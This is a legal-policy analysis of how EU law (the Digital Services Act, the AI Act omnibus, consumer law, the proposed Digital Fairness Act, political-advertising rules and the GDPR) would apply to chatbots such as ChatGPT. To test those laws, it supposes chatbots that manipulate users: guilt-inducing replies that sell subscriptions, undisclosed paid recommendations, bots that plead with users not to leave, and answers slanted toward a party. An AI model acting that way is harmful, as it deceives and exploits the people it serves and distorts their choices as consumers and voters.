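On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had included only Google Search and Bing. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies count them. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

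The Digital Services Act's strictest duties don't apply to ChatGPT yet. The official deadline, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, is four months after OpenAI is notified of the decision, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports differ on the date, and Rijo gives the end of December.

OpenAI will then have to assess the risks that its service creates for elections, fundamental rights, minors, users' wellbeing and public security, and take reasonable measures against them. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act lists consumer protection as one of these fundamental rights. The article covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects", whether or not they are intended, and does not require an identifiable victim.

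These duties suit a case that the AI Act handles badly, in which a chatbot's training data leads it to recommend a larger party to centrist voters. The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to look for such a skew, because the Dutch test of voting advice has made the problem foreseeable. If OpenAI finds one, it might have ChatGPT refer users to an established voting tool or decline to name a party.

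An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. OpenAI must publish the audit report and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential parts. The first risk assessment is due before France elects a president in spring 2027. But if the first audit takes until the end of 2027, voters may not see either document until early 2028.

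*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers can also request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. They might ask how often ChatGPT named each party when Polish users wanted voting advice, which test accounts can't show. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

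Unvetted researchers are entitled only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This is useful for studying social networks, where many posts are public, but less useful for studying chatbots, because usually only the user sees a chatbot's answers.

OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish an archive of the advertisements. The archive should make labelled advertisements easier to study, but it will be little help in studying recommendations that result from undisclosed commissions if OpenAI doesn't treat those recommendations as advertisements.

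The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), so a case opened in January 2027 would end between July 2028 and January 2029. The article also warns that the Commission is exposed to pressure from the United States over cases against American companies, because it is both a political body and the enforcer.

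### Whether ordinary conversations are covered

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. It is unclear how much of the service the designation covers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, suggests that it covers a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish MEP who helped negotiate the Digital Services Act, says ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She believes the law's strongest duties do not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency.

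Vermeulen and Lemoine say a broader reading is possible, because OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. They add that the designation does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions.

OpenAI could cite WhatsApp in reply. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences, and treated private messages separately (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). But those messages are personal correspondence, which EU law has long treated differently from a public service, while a conversation with ChatGPT involves only one person.

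The broader reading is more convincing for voting advice. A user may not notice whether ChatGPT searched the web before recommending a party, and the same model writes the answer either way. If only answers based on a search counted, OpenAI could reduce its duties by having the model answer more political questions without searching. The argument is weaker for somebody who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce, since those conversations have little to do with finding information.

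The Digital Services Act also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but only on online platforms. The ban does not cover ChatGPT because it is classed as a search engine, although OpenAI may have to treat manipulative design as a risk. The Next Web argues that classing ChatGPT as a platform would have had a drawback too. Platforms have legal protection for content that their users supply, and OpenAI might have claimed that protection for text its own model wrote.

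A chatbot can also come under these duties through the service that contains it. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which is built into the social network X. X is a designated platform, so it has to assess the risks that Grok creates there. A lender's loan-advice chatbot or a political party's own chatbot is far too small to be designated.

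### What the AI Office may do with these assessments

Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus links the AI Act to the Digital Services Act. If an AI system is, or is part of, a designated search engine or platform, the "first point of entry" for assessing it is the risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit under the Digital Services Act. For ChatGPT, the Commission would start with those documents rather than ask OpenAI for a separate set. The officials who read them may ask the AI Office whether one of the AI Act's bans applies, and the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act.

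The recital also limits how the two teams share evidence. Authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees", according to the Official Journal of the European Union. If officials enforcing the Digital Services Act obtained results from an internal OpenAI experiment in which guilt-inducing replies sold more subscriptions, they could use them in their own case. The AI Office could not use their copy to prove a breach of Article 5 unless OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI would have little reason to agree.

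The AI Office could demand the experiment again under its own powers, but only if it knew the experiment existed. If it had learned this from a colleague, OpenAI might argue that the new demand already used the protected information. The restriction protects companies from handing over documents for one purpose and facing a different accusation because of them. But it also means that one part of the Commission could hold good evidence of banned manipulation that another part couldn't use.

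Under the recital, authorities should also take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. OpenAI would therefore be unlikely to face the maximum fine under both laws for one manipulative feature.

### Hidden recommendations under consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a purchase. Like the AI Act, it applies to companies outside the EU that target consumers inside it.

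Article 5 of the AI Act takes its test of distorted behaviour from this directive but adds a requirement of significant harm.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Since 2022 the list has included showing search results without clearly disclosing that somebody paid for a higher ranking. This ban could apply to an assistant that calls a coffee machine "the best match for what you told me" because the manufacturer paid for the top position. If the shopper's question counts as a search query, which seems likely, a consumer authority needs to show only the payment and the missing disclosure, and doesn't have to prove that anyone bought the machine.

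The company might argue that a conversation isn't a list of search results. The authority could then rely on the directive's general rules against misleading people, including by hiding commercial intent. It would ask whether the practice was likely to change the decision of an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant. The Court of Justice has held that even entering a shop counts as such a decision, so following the assistant's link to a seller probably does too. The book experiment would be useful evidence.

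The directive also makes it much easier to deal with the assistant that costs 10 million people €12 each, because nobody has to decide whether small losses add up to significant harm. Harmed consumers are entitled to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, and a consumer group can seek these remedies for everyone at once. An authority can also require the company to prove its factual claims, including that a product is the best match.

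These rules offer less protection once the assistant discloses the payment, even though disclosure made no significant difference to shoppers' choices in the book experiment. A labelled recommendation can still be unlawful if its overall presentation deceives people, but that is harder to show than a missing label. The average-consumer standard is also hard to apply to replies that a chatbot adapts to one person. In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative design to business models that depend on keeping people engaged and to companies' advantage in power and information, so they want broader rules.

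The directive doesn't apply to a party asking for votes, because the party isn't selling anything. It may apply indirectly to an AI company that sells subscriptions by advertising its chatbot as politically neutral while training it to favour one party, since the company is making a false claim about its product. A consumer authority could act against the advertising, but the company could comply by dropping the claim without removing the chatbot's bias.

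### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. The new rules would start to apply 12 months after entry into force, so even with a quick agreement in 2027, they would probably not apply until 2028.

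The Digital Fairness Act's most important provision for chatbots is Article 10, which would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this would close a gap left by the Digital Services Act, whose similar ban covers only platforms. Article 10 would probably cover a companion chatbot that pleads with users whenever they try to leave. A single manipulative sentence is less certain to count as operating an interface, because the rule seems to be written for buttons and menus. The Commission could add new patterns to a blacklist without a full legislative procedure, which would help if chatbots developed unforeseen sales tactics.

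The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The current directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This would cover someone whose father has just died, whereas the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably excludes temporary distress. The current directive already uses similar wording for aggressive sales practices, so part of this protection exists.

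Article 12 would ban advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but according to the blog, Article 12 leaves this out. A chatbot could still time an offer for when a user is lonely without breaching Article 12, although Article 10 might apply.

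The Commission could investigate widespread infringements across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. At present, national authorities act in such cases, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well against AI agents. An agent that chooses and pays by itself may never show the consumer an interface.

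Another proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would more specifically require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general conversational chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only over time. The manipulation tests that developers have published don't show how to do this, since most cover single conversations.

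### When a chatbot's answer is political advertising

Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers political advertising in any medium. A message counts as political advertising if it comes from a political actor or is made on that actor's behalf, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law-making process. In both cases, the message is normally paid for, produced in-house or part of a campaign.

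| Chatbot output | Political advertising? |
|---|---|
| A party's own bot argues for the party | Probably yes, as an in-house message from a political actor |
| An AI company takes a party's money to describe its policies warmly | Yes |
| An AI company's owners slant the answers without payment | Uncertain |
| A chatbot favours one party because of its training data | No, because nobody designed it to influence a vote |
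| A voter asks a chatbot to help write a personal opinion | No |

Political advertising must carry a label that identifies it and names the sponsor, with further details about its funding and targeting. This goes well beyond the AI Act's notice that a chatbot is a machine. The labelling duties fall mainly on companies that publish or deliver advertising as a service, so it is less clear what a party must disclose when it runs a chatbot on its own website. National authorities enforce the rules and can impose fines of up to 6% of annual income, budget or turnover.

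The hardest case in the table is a chatbot that its owners deliberately slant without being paid to. An authority could argue that the owners produced the messages in-house and designed them to influence an election. The company would answer that it is not a political actor, that it has no sponsor, and that its chatbot merely answers questions. The regulation also protects political opinions expressed under editorial responsibility unless somebody pays for them. The company might claim similar freedom, though that would fit poorly with telling users that its chatbot is neutral. An authority would still need proof of the design, such as training instructions, and legislators plainly had campaigns and their suppliers in mind.

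### Profiling people by political opinion

The General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as sensitive data. A company or party needs a person's explicit consent to use them, with a few exceptions, such as a party's handling of its own members' data. The protection extends to opinions that software infers. If a chatbot infers from questions about rent and bus fares that a user leans left, and picks its arguments accordingly, it is processing sensitive data even though the user never named a party.

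The political advertising regulation is stricter for targeted online advertisements. It bans targeting them through profiling with sensitive data, and it allows the use of other personal data only if the person provided it and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. A party's chatbot that adapts its arguments to each voter's inferred politics would probably break these rules if its replies count as targeted advertising.

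Unlike the AI Act, data protection law lets people claim compensation, including for distress. They can also request the data a company holds about them. A voter could ask OpenAI for stored conversations and any political profile, and a group of voters could compare what they received. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for OpenAI because OpenAI's Dublin company is responsible for European users' data.

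None of this helps if a chatbot gives everyone the same slanted answer. A chatbot can favour one party without any information about its users, and in the experiments on political persuasion, tailoring arguments to individuals added very little to their persuasiveness.

### Cases against chatbots so far

Italy has produced the clearest examples. Its data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025. The decision cited inadequate age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), so it doesn't establish that Replika manipulated anyone. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.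 The DeepSeek case is much closer to deception, but it concerned what users knew about the product's reliability and included no allegation that DeepSeek steered their choices.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act over its use of Grok. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches unrelated to Grok.

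The Commission's action on TikTok may be a better guide to how it could treat companion chatbots. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission told TikTok to change a design it considered addictive or face heavy fines. If the Commission can treat endless scrolling as a risk that a company must reduce, it could do the same for a chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving. There is no sign of a comparable case about a chatbot that misled voters or pushed shoppers towards paid products.

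### Whether these laws fill the gap

Existing law already covers much of what critics want new rules for. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises an argument that consumer, platform and data protection law already apply in part to manipulative design and unfair personalisation. Before ChatGPT was designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), BNN Bloomberg quoted Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface as saying that OpenAI already had to manage risks under the AI Act, "but the DSA could widen the scope".

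This view is largely right for shoppers. Consumer law can handle the hidden payment, the €12 overcharge and the offer timed to a bereavement without the AI Act. But a consumer authority, like an AI authority, has the practical problem of finding out what the chatbot told people and who paid for it.

One objection to having so many laws is that they divide responsibility among regulators. If a political party instructed ChatGPT to work out voters' politics and frighten them with invented claims, a national authority and the AI Office would already share the case under the AI Act. A data protection authority would look at the profiling, and perhaps another body would look at the missing sponsor label. The Commission's Digital Services Act team would ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk to the election. Each could reasonably wait for another to start, and recital 32 limits what information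 two of them may share.

The overlap between these laws has some value. If the AI Office can't prove significant harm, a data protection authority may still be able to prove that the party used voters' political opinions without their consent, which is a simpler question. If only one authority could act, and it applied only one test, voters would have no other protection when a case failed that test. Splitting enforcement among five bodies does the most damage in the weeks before a vote, when they would have to agree quickly on who acts.

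These overlapping laws still leave gaps. If a chatbot with 20 million EU users favours one party because of its training, but its provider isn't paid for this and its answers don't depend on who the user is, it is too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties and outside the other three laws. Only the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk might require anyone to check for the bias, and the Code leaves that judgement largely to the provider. The simplest remedy would be to require providers of widely used chatbots that give voting advice to test them for political bias and publish the results. The threshold for this duty should be well below 45 million users.
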